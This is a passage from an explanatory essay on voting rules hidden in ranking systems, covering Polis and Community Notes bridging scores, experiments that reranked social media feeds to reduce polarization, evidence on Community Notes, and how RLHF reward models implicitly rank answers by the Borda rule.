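Polis, an open-source tool that Taiwan has used for public consultations, handles groups more explicitly. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then divides them into two to five groups, choosing the number that best fits the votes.

Polis can then sort the statements by a score called group-informed consensus. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of score as the product of the groups' approval rates. If 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of another approve of a statement, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A statement scores zero if nobody in one of the groups approves of it, however popular it is in the others.

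Both systems produce a single public result, unlike a personalised feed. Participants also give their judgements deliberately, so there is no need to guess whether an angry reply was a vote in favour.

### How a note with 90 percent approval can lose

Suppose 100 people rate two notes, P and Q. Ninety of them hold position +1 and ten hold position −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, we set $\mu$ and every rater's generosity to zero and ignore the penalties. All 90 people in the larger group approve of P, and nobody in the smaller group does. Eighty percent of each group approve of Q, which is 72 people in the larger group and 8 in the smaller.

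With the positions fixed, finding a note's score amounts to drawing the straight line that best fits the ratings, with raters' positions along the bottom and their ratings up the side. The slope of the line is the note's slant, and its height at position zero is the note's score. For P, the line must pass through 1 at position +1 and through 0 at position −1:

$$i_P + f_P = 1, \qquad i_P - f_P = 0, \qquad \text{so } i_P = 0.5 \text{ and } f_P = 0.5.$$

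For Q, the line is flat at 0.8, so the score is 0.8 and the slant is zero.

| Rule | Note P | Note Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all raters who approve | 0.90 | 0.80 | P |
| Community Notes score, simplified | 0.50 | 0.80 | Q |
| Product of the groups' approval rates, as in Polis | 0 | 0.64 | Q |

On X, the general level $\mu$ and the average rater's generosity are each about 0.17, so we must subtract about 0.34 from these simplified scores before comparing them with the threshold of 0.40. P then scores 0.16 and stays hidden, while Q scores 0.46 and appears.

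The scores of 0.5 and 0.8 do not depend on the sizes of the two groups. P would still score 0.5 if the larger group contained 60 people or 99. A vote in the smaller group therefore has more effect on the score. Q's score falls by 0.05 if one of the ten people in the smaller group withdraws their approval, but by less than 0.006 if one of the ninety in the larger group does.

The result also depends on where zero lies, which the example took as given. On X, the model could add the same amount to every rater's position and adjust the notes' scores to compensate, without changing any prediction. Only the penalties determine where zero lies, and the penalty on raters' positions favours a zero close to the average rater. In the example, the average position is 0.8, where the height of P's line is 0.9, its overall approval rate. With zero there, P would beat Q after all.

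If one group has far more raters, the score could therefore move back towards majority rule, although the penalty on notes' scores may push it the other way. Requiring four "helpful" ratings from each side helps guard against this. P has none from the smaller group, so it would stay hidden as long as the model put zero somewhere between the two groups.

### Concurrent majorities

Some constitutions require concurrent majorities, meaning that a proposal needs a majority in each of several groups. The Northern Ireland Assembly, for example, can pass certain contested measures only with the support of both unionist and nationalist members. Community Notes comes close to such a rule. On the simplified scale, a note must score above 0.74 to appear. If everyone on one side approves, the note needs approval from about 48 percent of the other side. If the two sides approve equally, it needs 74 percent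 of each, which is stricter than requiring an ordinary majority of each.

Q's victory violates majority rule, because eighteen people approve of P but not Q, and only eight approve of Q but not P. By May's theorem, any rule that picks Q must violate at least one of the theorem's conditions, and this rule violates anonymity. If someone in the larger group who approves of P swapped ballots with someone in the smaller group who doesn't, P would still have 90 approvals, but its score would rise from 0.5 to about 0.54. The rule is anonymous only if people swap their entire rating histories, because they would then swap positions on the scale too.

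Giving up equal votes on each note is easier to justify for a fact-check than for most decisions. Whether a note is accurate and useful is partly a matter of fact, and on matters of fact, agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently. Ninety people who share a viewpoint may all be making the same mistake. Helpful ratings from people who usually disagree with them are better evidence than another ten votes from the same side.

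The argument is much weaker for questions about what people want, such as whether a town should build a swimming pool. The ninety who want the pool are stating their own preference, which the other ten don't need to confirm.

Concurrent majorities can also let a minority block things without good reason. The American politician John C. Calhoun made the best-known case for them before the Civil War, to protect the slaveholding South. When a note is blocked on X, the post appears without it, so the veto favours whoever is spreading the claim. The bar for notes is high in practice, since by January 2025 only 7.9 percent of them had "helpful" status, although about 60 percent of all ratings were "helpful".

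### Which divide, and who chooses it?

A rule of this kind protects only the minorities that the model can detect. Community Notes places users on one scale, so it gives no special protection to a religious minority whose members are spread along the whole scale. Revel and colleagues imagine a platform for fans of two rival basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks, where the only posts that both sides approve of are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams. Ranking by diverse approval could fill the site with posts about Allen, although few people came to read about him.

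More scales wouldn't necessarily help. Selvam and colleagues warn that the algorithm might start to bridge people who differ in their taste for humour or writing tone. Polis avoids some of this by working out new groups for each conversation, but its designers still chose the grouping method and the limit of five groups.

The Ash Center's *Bridging-Based Ranking*, a summary of a longer report by Ovadya, proposes letting the affected population decide what recommendation systems should reward. That would answer the objection, but only by relying on another democratic procedure. If a company imposes a bridging formula, that formula has no more authority than an engagement formula the company might impose, even if its results are fairer.

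### Blandness and false balance

Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that ranking by diverse approval could promote harmless content that does nothing for political trust. For example, people who disagree about almost everything may still like the same posts about cats. Serious discussions have this problem too, because vague statements are easier to agree on than precise ones. Two sides can both endorse sharing benefits "fairly" while disagreeing about who should get what.

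ICIP's essay describes online dialogues in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced five joint demands to world leaders, each with more than 90 percent support on both sides. But some of the most widely supported "values" and "visions" were rather vague. The essay suggests that bridging works best where organisers have already built some trust and given participants time to think. Those conditions are more typical of a small consultation than of a global platform. Community Notes is less prone to blandness than a general feed would be, because each note has to be about a particular post.

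Agreement can also be wrong. Left and right may share a prejudice against the same disadvantaged group, and a post expressing it would rank high under diverse approval. When the evidence supports one side, an accurate note may stay hidden because the other side rejects it and the formula counts that rejection against the note. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may be too neutral a goal on its own, especially where the quality of information matters more than mutual understanding. A platform can add separate standards for accuracy or human rights, but somebody has to set them without waiting for the two sides to agree.

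Tech Policy Press' *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It* argues that pushing citizens towards consensus may interfere with processes a democracy needs to find the best way forward. Campaigners for an unpopular cause may have to be divisive for years before they win anyone over.

This objection is partly mistaken, because bridging doesn't require people to adopt the same opinions. A reader can approve of an opponent's post as fair or interesting while rejecting its conclusion. But a platform with only a "like" button can't easily distinguish respect from agreement, so a ranking built on likes may still favour the political centre.

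Ovadya and Thorburn also reply that engagement ranking already shapes public debate and has rarely faced such scrutiny. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that keeping engagement ranking is neutral. It doesn't show that bridging should be the default for every subject. A platform could use bridging for fact-checks and comment sections without applying it to the whole feed.

### Strategic rating

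Members of the Northern Ireland Assembly publicly register as unionist, nationalist or other. On Community Notes, a person's side depends on how they have rated notes, so dishonest ratings can change which side they appear to be on. Because agreement between sides counts for so much, coordinated accounts could gain by posing as people who disagree with each other.

Selvam and colleagues tested this possibility on X's published data, using the core model without most of X's other safeguards. In up to about a tenth of the cases with below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have lifted the note over the threshold. X has since added a check that recalculates a note's score using only ratings it solicited from contributors, and it doesn't show the note if the two scores differ greatly. This makes manipulation harder because a group can no longer rely on choosing which notes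 it rates.

Blocking a note may be easier than promoting one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes how an account called Shadow of Ezra posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. A note correcting it reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and after about a day the note lost its status. The timing suggests the appeal worked, though other raters could also have changed the result.

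In simulations by Truong and colleagues, saboteurs who marked down good notes from one side could suppress at least 90 percent of those notes once they made up roughly 5 to 20 percent of all raters. The share needed depended on how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they chose to rate. The filter against unreliable raters then failed because the saboteurs had shifted the outcomes it used to judge reliability. The simulations assume that saboteurs can recognise good notes and don't include all of X's current defences, so the percentages are best read as a warning about the design.

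The model can also violate monotonicity, because a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score. Suppose several people close to position −0.5 all rate a note "helpful", so that a flat line at height 1 fits their ratings. Someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful". A line through both points climbs from 0 at position −1 to 1 at position −0.5 and reaches 2 at position zero, so the note's score rises from 1 to 2.

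The penalties make the jump smaller in practice, but Selvam and colleagues prove that it can happen. It requires a tight cluster of raters on one side and a more extreme critic from the same side, whereas engagement ranking can fail this way whenever someone writes an angry reply. A note supported by only one side would stay hidden anyway, because X requires "helpful" ratings from both.

### Proportional representation as a rival

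Bridging ranks highest whatever different groups can all accept, whereas proportional representation gives each sizeable group something of its own, whether or not the others like it.

Revel and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 people and ten places. Sixty people approve of one set of ten options, and the other forty approve of a different ten. If the places go to the options with the most approvals, the first set fills all ten. Diverse approval doesn't correct this, because every option has zero approval in one of the groups. A proportional selection would contain six options from the first set and four from the second.

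A comment section can divide its places like this, but a single fact-check can't, because X either shows the note to everyone or doesn't. This is a good reason to use different rules for the two. When there are several places to fill, a minority can choose what goes in some of them without being able to block what others choose for the rest.

Revel and colleagues add a modest form of proportionality to comment ranking, called justified representation. Suppose a platform has $n$ users and features $k$ comments. A group of users deserves one of the places if it has at least $n/k$ members and they all approve of the same comment. Justified representation requires that at least one member of every such group approve of at least one featured comment.

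With 100 users and ten places, a group needs ten members to qualify, so a selection that ignores the minority of forty fails. A selection with nine comments from the majority's set and one from the minority's would pass, because all forty approve of that one comment. The requirement therefore stops a platform from shutting out a large group with shared views, but it can leave that group with far less than its proportional share, which here would be four places.

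Its main advantage over diverse approval is that nobody has to define the groups in advance. Any users who agree on a comment can form one, so the relevant groups on an article about a city budget may differ from those on a report on a basketball game. It also corrects a weakness of bridging. In another of Revel and colleagues' examples, six users are split into two camps and the platform features three comments. The comments with the highest diverse approval all appeal to the same two people, one from each camp, and the other four users approve of none of the featured comments.

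A platform can combine the constraint with any score. It first picks enough comments to represent every group that qualifies, then fills the rest of the $k$ places with the highest-scoring comments. The loss in score is measured by the ratio of the best possible total to the total with the constraint, so 1 means that nothing is lost. In the worst case, this ratio can be as high as $k$ for diverse approval and has no limit for a text classifier. But if users fall into $g$ groups, each with a comment that all its members approve of, $g$ comments are enough to represent everybody and the ratio is at most $k/(k-g)$. For eight places and three groups, that is 8/5, or 1.6.

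Revel and colleagues tried this on comments about American campus protests from Remesh, a service that collects written opinions and votes from large groups. About 300 people took part in each of two sessions. For each of ten questions, the researchers used three scores to select eight comments per score, once with the constraint and once without. They measured a comment's diverse approval as the lowest of its approval rates among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants.

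| Score used to rank comments | Users with no comment they approve of | The same, with the constraint | Average cost of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Diverse approval | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Text classifier for bridging qualities | 4% | 2% | 1.18 |

Diverse approval left out almost as many people as counting approvals did, because a comment can appeal to some people on the left, in the centre and on the right without appealing to many others in each group. The constraint removed most of this problem and lowered the score by about 6 percent. Satisfying it took at most two of the eight comments.

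The text classifier left out the fewest people, although it doesn't use their votes. Perhaps reasoned and respectful comments appeal widely. But each participant had voted on only a few comments, and Remesh had predicted the rest of their votes. Revel and colleagues suggest that these predictions may have favoured longer comments, which the classifier also tends to score higher. They re-ranked old comments rather than running a live discussion, so the test can't show how people would have responded to the new selection.

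A real platform would also have to decide whether to count all users as voters or only those who saw the post, a question Revel and colleagues leave open. The question hardly arises in a session with 300 invited participants, but on a large platform the answer determines $n$, and therefore how many people a minority needs before the rule has to represent it.

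## What happened when alternative rankings were tested on real users?

Testing how people respond to a different ranking requires changing live feeds, and several teams have done this without a platform's help. They ask volunteers to install a browser extension that intercepts posts from the platform, sends them to the researchers' server and displays them in a new order.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment to compare several alternative rankings on several platforms at once. The experiment involved 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X and ran from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The researchers held a competition for new rankings, chose three winners with help from a panel of academics, and picked two more rankings themselves. Those two were built on classifiers from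 Google's Jigsaw unit and partly funded by Jigsaw. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group, which kept the platforms' own order.

### Five alternative feeds

The simplest ranking, called Uprank Bridging, reordered posts and comments by the average of six classifier scores: reasoning, personal stories, shared outlook, compassion, respect and curiosity. The team had planned to include nuance but dropped it because that classifier mostly measured comment length. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic used the same six scores and subtracted nine others, including those for insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage. Both rankings moved a typical post by about 30 percent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50, without adding or removing anything.

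Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. These posts made up at most 15 percent of what a person saw in a day. A quarter came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning outlets and half from centrist outlets. Add News matched the posts to subjects that had already appeared in the person's feed.

Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that the language model GPT-4o judged to defy expectations about the two parties. One example in the model's instructions was Texas producing more solar energy than California.

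Diverse Approval came closest to voting across groups. It replaced political posts with other ones that an average Republican and an average Democrat would supposedly both find "valuable, interesting, and engaging". A smaller language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave each post a mark from 1 to 5 on behalf of each party. A post needed at least 3 from both, and its score was the lower of the two marks.

### Slightly less polarization

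The main outcome was affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. The researchers asked people to rate their feelings towards each party's voters from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. When they pooled all five rankings, as planned in advance, the combined index was 0.027 standard deviations (SD) lower than in the control group. On the 100-point scale, the gap shrank by about 1.5 points, against an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues note that the American gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year, so this reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth.

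The effect is very small by the usual conventions, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. The effect on the index was significant at the standard 5 percent level, but the effect on the 100-point scale alone wasn't. Polarization was also one of ten main outcomes the team had planned to test. Even if a treatment does nothing, ten independent tests have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction, but the team compared them all with the same control group, so an oddity in that group would have shifted all five results together.

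People felt warmer towards the other side by 0.025 SD and cooler towards their own by 0.028 SD, and both changes narrow the gap. Neither is statistically significant by itself, but if both are real, about half of the improvement comes from people liking their own party less.

There was no detectable change in most other outcomes, including well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how far the other party supports violence. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Reported experience worsened by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether users had made a meaningful connection on the platform, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought was bad for the world.

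Time spent rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X and fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit. These changes amount to seconds, but participants spent only about three minutes a day on X on their computers, so the rise there was about a tenth. Stray and colleagues conclude that no one should assume a platform's existing ranking strikes the best balance between profit and social good.

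The team presents these figures as covering all five rankings, but they are almost identical to its results for the two Jigsaw rankings combined. A plain average of the five separate effects on X is only about 0.13 minutes. The team doesn't explain the match, so the claim that alternative rankings in general raised time on X is less certain than the abstract suggests.

### The rankings one by one

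The effects below are differences from the control group. A dagger marks those that are significant at the 5 percent level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | Reported experience (SD) | Minutes a day on X | Minutes a day on Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 | −0.30 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† | −0.37† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 | −0.38† |
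| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† | −0.46† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† | +0.06 |

Only two rankings significantly reduced polarization. One was Add News, which also made people's experience somewhat worse. Its designers had hoped it would help people tell true headlines from false ones, but it didn't. The other was Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, which has the best record overall because it had no significant effect on experience and increased time on X the most.

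The polarization column does not reliably show which rankings worked better than others. The 95 percent confidence interval for Diverse Approval runs from about −0.046 to +0.024, so its true effect could be as large as that of Add News, or it could have made polarization slightly worse. According to the project's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, the team planned for about 1,500 people per ranking, enough for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. The largest effect it found was less than half that. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's summary, Stray acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the rankings apart.

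### Did Diverse Approval test cross-group voting?

The weak result for Diverse Approval is limited evidence against ranking by agreement across groups, because the ranking relied on a language model's guesses about what the average Republican and the average Democrat would think. The team didn't systematically check these guesses against real people's opinions. On Community Notes, by contrast, the score depends on ratings from real people who have disagreed with one another in the past.

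An average is also a poor substitute for a vote because it hides disagreement that a vote would reveal. If half of all Republicans would rate a post 5 and the other half would rate it 1, the average is 3, so the post would pass even though half the party strongly dislikes it.

The model could also select posts only from sources that the researchers had chosen, including news media without a strong slant, civil society organisations, state governors, members of Congress and some Reddit discussion boards. In Dahl's terms, the researchers controlled the agenda, because a post from any other source couldn't be selected, however many people in both parties liked it.

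Several practical differences could also have affected the result. Diverse Approval changed only posts, while the two Jigsaw rankings reordered comments too. It started a month later, and on Facebook it had run for just over a week when the pre-election survey began. The late start can't be the whole explanation, because Add News started just as late.

So the experiment provides little evidence on whether cross-group approval is a good way to combine preferences. To test that, researchers would need to collect approvals from members of both parties, build a feed from them and ask whether members of each party preferred the result. The closest evidence here is that people's reported experience barely changed under Diverse Approval, while their time on X fell by about a sixth. The drop is only weak evidence against the ranking, because time spent is an unreliable guide to what people want.

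The two rankings with significant effects didn't count anyone's approval either. One applied a fixed idea of good conversation to every post and comment, and the other relied on lists of reputable newspapers and broadcasters, so both are closer to editing than to voting. They are evidence that different content can slightly soften people's feelings, but a platform could get the same benefit from a good editor.

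### Who stayed, and what the extension missed

The team screened more than 250,000 people, of whom 17,095 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. People in the control group and the five ranking groups dropped out of the surveys at similar rates, so the losses probably didn't bias the comparison between groups. But people who keep a researcher's extension on their computer for months may not react to a feed as others would.

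The sample also leaned left, with 62 percent identifying as Democrats or leaning Democratic. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which isn't statistically significant. The effect may therefore have come mainly from X, though the estimate for this smaller group is less precise.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, where participants could still see the usual feed. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking on every device. They also expect less polarized users to share less polarizing posts, and authors and politicians to adapt to what the new ranking rewards. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test either of these last two effects. Adaptation could also go wrong, since authors who have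 learned to write posts that attract replies could learn to write ones that a classifier wrongly labels as compassionate.

According to the project's summary, one-off exercises such as watching an advertisement or taking a quiz reduce the gap by 5.4 points on average, far more than any of these feeds did, but the effect wears off. A ranking, by contrast, can run indefinitely. The novelty of the new feeds should also have worn off after several months.

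### Moving hostile posts down the feed

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge borrowed its method from a shorter experiment on X, published in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025). Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they expected to polarize people and left most of the feed alone. Chronological feeds, by contrast, reorder everything, and experiments with them have found no effect on affective polarization.

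An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes how a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and these made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

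The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, it then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group, which cut the number they saw by 91 percent. In the other, it took hostile posts that matched people's own politics from other participants' feeds and added them to theirs, which raised the number they saw by 23 percent. Each experiment had its own control group.

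| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, day after the study (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these effects are statistically significant. The effects in the two directions were nearly equal and opposite, which makes a fluke less likely. The effects on warmth were similar for Democrats and Republicans. The effects on emotions didn't show up in the survey after the study, so they were probably brief. Nobody checked whether the warmth lasted beyond the following day. The study only included people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the effect on people who mostly follow football would probably be smaller.

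Stray and colleagues present the 2.1 points as comparable with their own 1.5, but the measures differ slightly. Piccardi and colleagues report warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues report the gap between the two parties. Still, the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone, because they used different rankings and samples and both found small effects in the same direction.

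Accounts differ on whether the calmer feed reduced engagement on X. The 2024 version found no statistically significant drop in time spent on X, likes or reshares among people shown fewer hostile posts. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, a news report on the published paper, reports that these people spent slightly less time on the platform and gave fewer likes. The small differences in the 2024 version were also mostly decreases, so a modest loss of engagement is plausible.

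The classifier grew out of earlier work by Chenyan Jia, a co-author of the *Science* paper, and colleagues. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, they proposed that a ranking should minimise such attitudes, much as an ordinary feed is designed to maximise engagement. They turned social scientists' existing survey measures of these attitudes into instructions for a language model. According to Piccardi and colleagues, the model's labels matched those of trained human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another, and reranking a fixed feed by these labels reduced polarization in a laboratory setting. The experiment on X then tested the idea on people's own feeds.

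Jia told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts from people's feeds, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Someone who scrolled far enough could still find every hostile post, but few people scroll that far. Most participants reported that the extension made no difference to their experience of X.

The choice of the eight attitudes can also be disputed. Most people would agree that support for political violence threatens democracy. It is less clear that opposition to working with the other party does, since voters may elect a party to refuse compromise. Requiring four attitudes protects a post that only calls for standing firm, but the researchers chose both the list and the threshold.

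### A calmer feed on Bluesky

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers there can test a complete ranking instead of reordering posts the platform has already selected. William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third, their "diversified extremity" feed, reduced the reach of the most prolific posters, showed fewer toxic posts and was more likely to show constructive ones.

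According to Northwestern University, where Brady works, the engagement feed showed people about 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. Its users came to think that people in their network were more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. The diversified feed gave people a more accurate picture of others' standards, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. People didn't significantly change how they posted, liked or shared.

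Two peer reviewers of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026) objected to the researchers' original name for their new feed, "representative". The planned feed filtered out toxic posts and reserved at least a quarter of its partisan content for the other side, so it didn't show people a fair sample of what others were saying. One reviewer wrote that if the researchers wanted a fair sample, they could simply pick posts at random. The other suggested that a representative feed might turn out to be the most polarizing of the three. Nobody has tested that, but a feed designed to calm people may need different posts from one designed to represent them.

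### How well Community Notes works

Community Notes, which has run on X for years, is a better test of cross-group approval than any of these experiments, because real people rate the notes and their ratings decide which ones appear. But X didn't assign notes to posts at random, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same posts without notes.

Its most obvious weakness is that it is slow. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) studied about 30,000 notes on health-related posts. Half of the misleading posts waited more than 10.4 hours for their first note, and voting on a note typically took another 7.2 hours. Almost 88 percent of the notes never got a verdict and so never appeared to ordinary readers. *Beyond the Crowd* attributes this to a shortage of votes. The requirement for agreement between the two sides probably contributes too, since it leaves some notes undecided even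 when they have plenty of ratings.

The notes that do appear seem to reduce sharing. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cut the further growth in a post's reposts by 55 percent for right-leaning posts (393 fewer reposts on average) and 42 percent for left-leaning ones (198 fewer). A very late note may have the opposite effect by drawing attention to a post that people had stopped sharing.

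Other researchers have reached conflicting results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) describes a study that found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by an average of 61 percent, and a later analysis by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation. The delay before a note appears could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a false post would get 1,000 reposts, 800 of them before its note appears. If the note then prevents 55 percent of the remaining 200, it stops 110 reposts, or 11 percent of the total, which a study of overall engagement could easily miss.

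*Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) reports that people are more likely to delete or retract a post once it has a note, but that readers also post angrier and more disgusted replies to it. On X this could partly defeat the purpose of the note, because the ranking formula for the main feed counts a predicted reply in a post's favour. The formula could then help spread a post that the notes system, which counts approval across groups, is correcting.

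Both sides do seem to trust the notes. In a 2024 experiment described in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Americans, whatever their politics, found the notes more trustworthy than a bare label saying that fact-checkers or other users had checked the post. People who saw the notes also got better at recognising misleading posts. The cross-party vote may not be the reason, because only the notes explained what was wrong with a post. A fairer comparison would test the notes against equally full explanations by professional fact-checkers.

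### Better, or more democratic?

If Facebook, Reddit and X all adopted Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, and it worked as well for everyone as it did in the experiment, their users would dislike one another slightly less. But users wouldn't have chosen the new ranking, and they couldn't change how much it rewards compassion or penalises outrage. Judging by Piccardi and colleagues' participants, most wouldn't notice it. The companies would have introduced a better ranking by the same undemocratic procedure as the old one. Kolodny's objection to the engineer who gives people what they want applies equally to an engineer who makes them kinder.

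A ranking could also be democratic and have worse effects. If users debated how to rank posts, voted as equals and chose a feed full of outrage, their decision would have democratic authority even if it made them more hostile to one another.

A defender of bridging might reply that elections work badly if each party's supporters see the other's as enemies, so a ranking that reduces hostility may protect democracy without being democratic itself, as an independent court does. This is a good reason to want such a ranking, but it's uncertain whether reducing hostility protects democracy. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence that affective polarization weakens support for democratic norms or leads to violence. In their own experiment, support for partisan violence didn't fall when polarization did.

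The case is stronger when a feed improves what people know. A voter who wrongly believes that most people tolerate abuse is judging other citizens on false information. By correcting that belief, the feed on Bluesky helped with what Dahl called enlightened understanding, one of the conditions for a fair vote. This better equips people to make collective decisions, although the feed doesn't give them any to make.

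Experiments like these would be most useful to people who did have such a decision to make. Add News made its users slightly less hostile but also made their time online slightly worse. No experiment can settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile, because the answer depends on how much people care about each effect. Users could vote on it after seeing the results, or a parliament could decide for them.

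## Which voting rule is hidden in training AI on human comparisons?

Companies that build chatbots also combine many people's judgements into one result. They show people pairs of answers to the same request, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares RLHF with voting, because people state preferences between options and those preferences determine how the model behaves for everyone.

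In that respect, RLHF is closer to an election than a personalised feed is. The people who compare the answers also know they are being asked which one is better. But the company still needs a way to combine their comparisons. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the training formula already contains a voting rule, even if its designers meant to stay neutral.

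### From comparisons to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that has learned to continue text. Hired raters see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the better one. The company can't ask them about every answer the model might ever give, so it uses their choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer $y$ a score $r(y)$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952:

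$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer whose score is 1 higher wins 73 percent of the time, and one whose score is 3 higher wins 95 percent. To fit the model, the company chooses the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the sum of $-\log\sigma(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser}))$ over all the comparisons.

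The formula allows only one set of scores. If Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, the fitting procedure treats their disagreement as noise, as if a single person had sometimes chosen at random. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the scores as those of a "mythical" user.

In the last stage, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it began. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research, give the probability of each answer after perfect training:

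$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the answer's probability under the original model, and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that reward models of this kind rank answers by the Borda rule if raters make unlimited comparisons, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and the model can give each answer any score. This means one answer scores higher than another exactly when it wins a larger share of its comparisons. Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

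At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score no longer improves matters. Setting that derivative to zero gives, for every answer $y$,

$$\operatorname*{average}_{z}\; P(y \succ z) \;=\; \operatorname*{average}_{z}\; \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

where $z$ runs over all the answers and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who really prefer $y$ to $z$. (Each answer ties with itself, which adds one half on both sides.) The left-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its actual average win rate. The right-hand side is the average win rate that the model predicts, and it rises with $r(y)$. So an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher $r$.

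Suppose 60 percent of raters rank three answers in the order a, b, c, and the other 40 percent rank them b, c, a. Answer a wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is 0.6. Answer b wins 40 percent of its comparisons with a and all of those with c, for an average of 0.7. Answer c scores 0.2. The reward model therefore puts b first, even though a is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each rival.

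Solving the equations gives scores of about 0 for a, 0.31 for b and −1.24 for c. The table compares the raters' choices with the choices these scores predict.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first answer | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The model is wrong about every pair and picks the wrong winner between a and b, but it gets every average right. Answer a, for example, averages 60 percent in both columns.

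Further training can magnify a small error in the scores. If the original model gave the three answers equal probability, training with $\beta = 1$ would raise answer b's probability to 51 percent and answer a's to 38 percent. With $\beta = 10$, answer b's probability would be about 95 percent.

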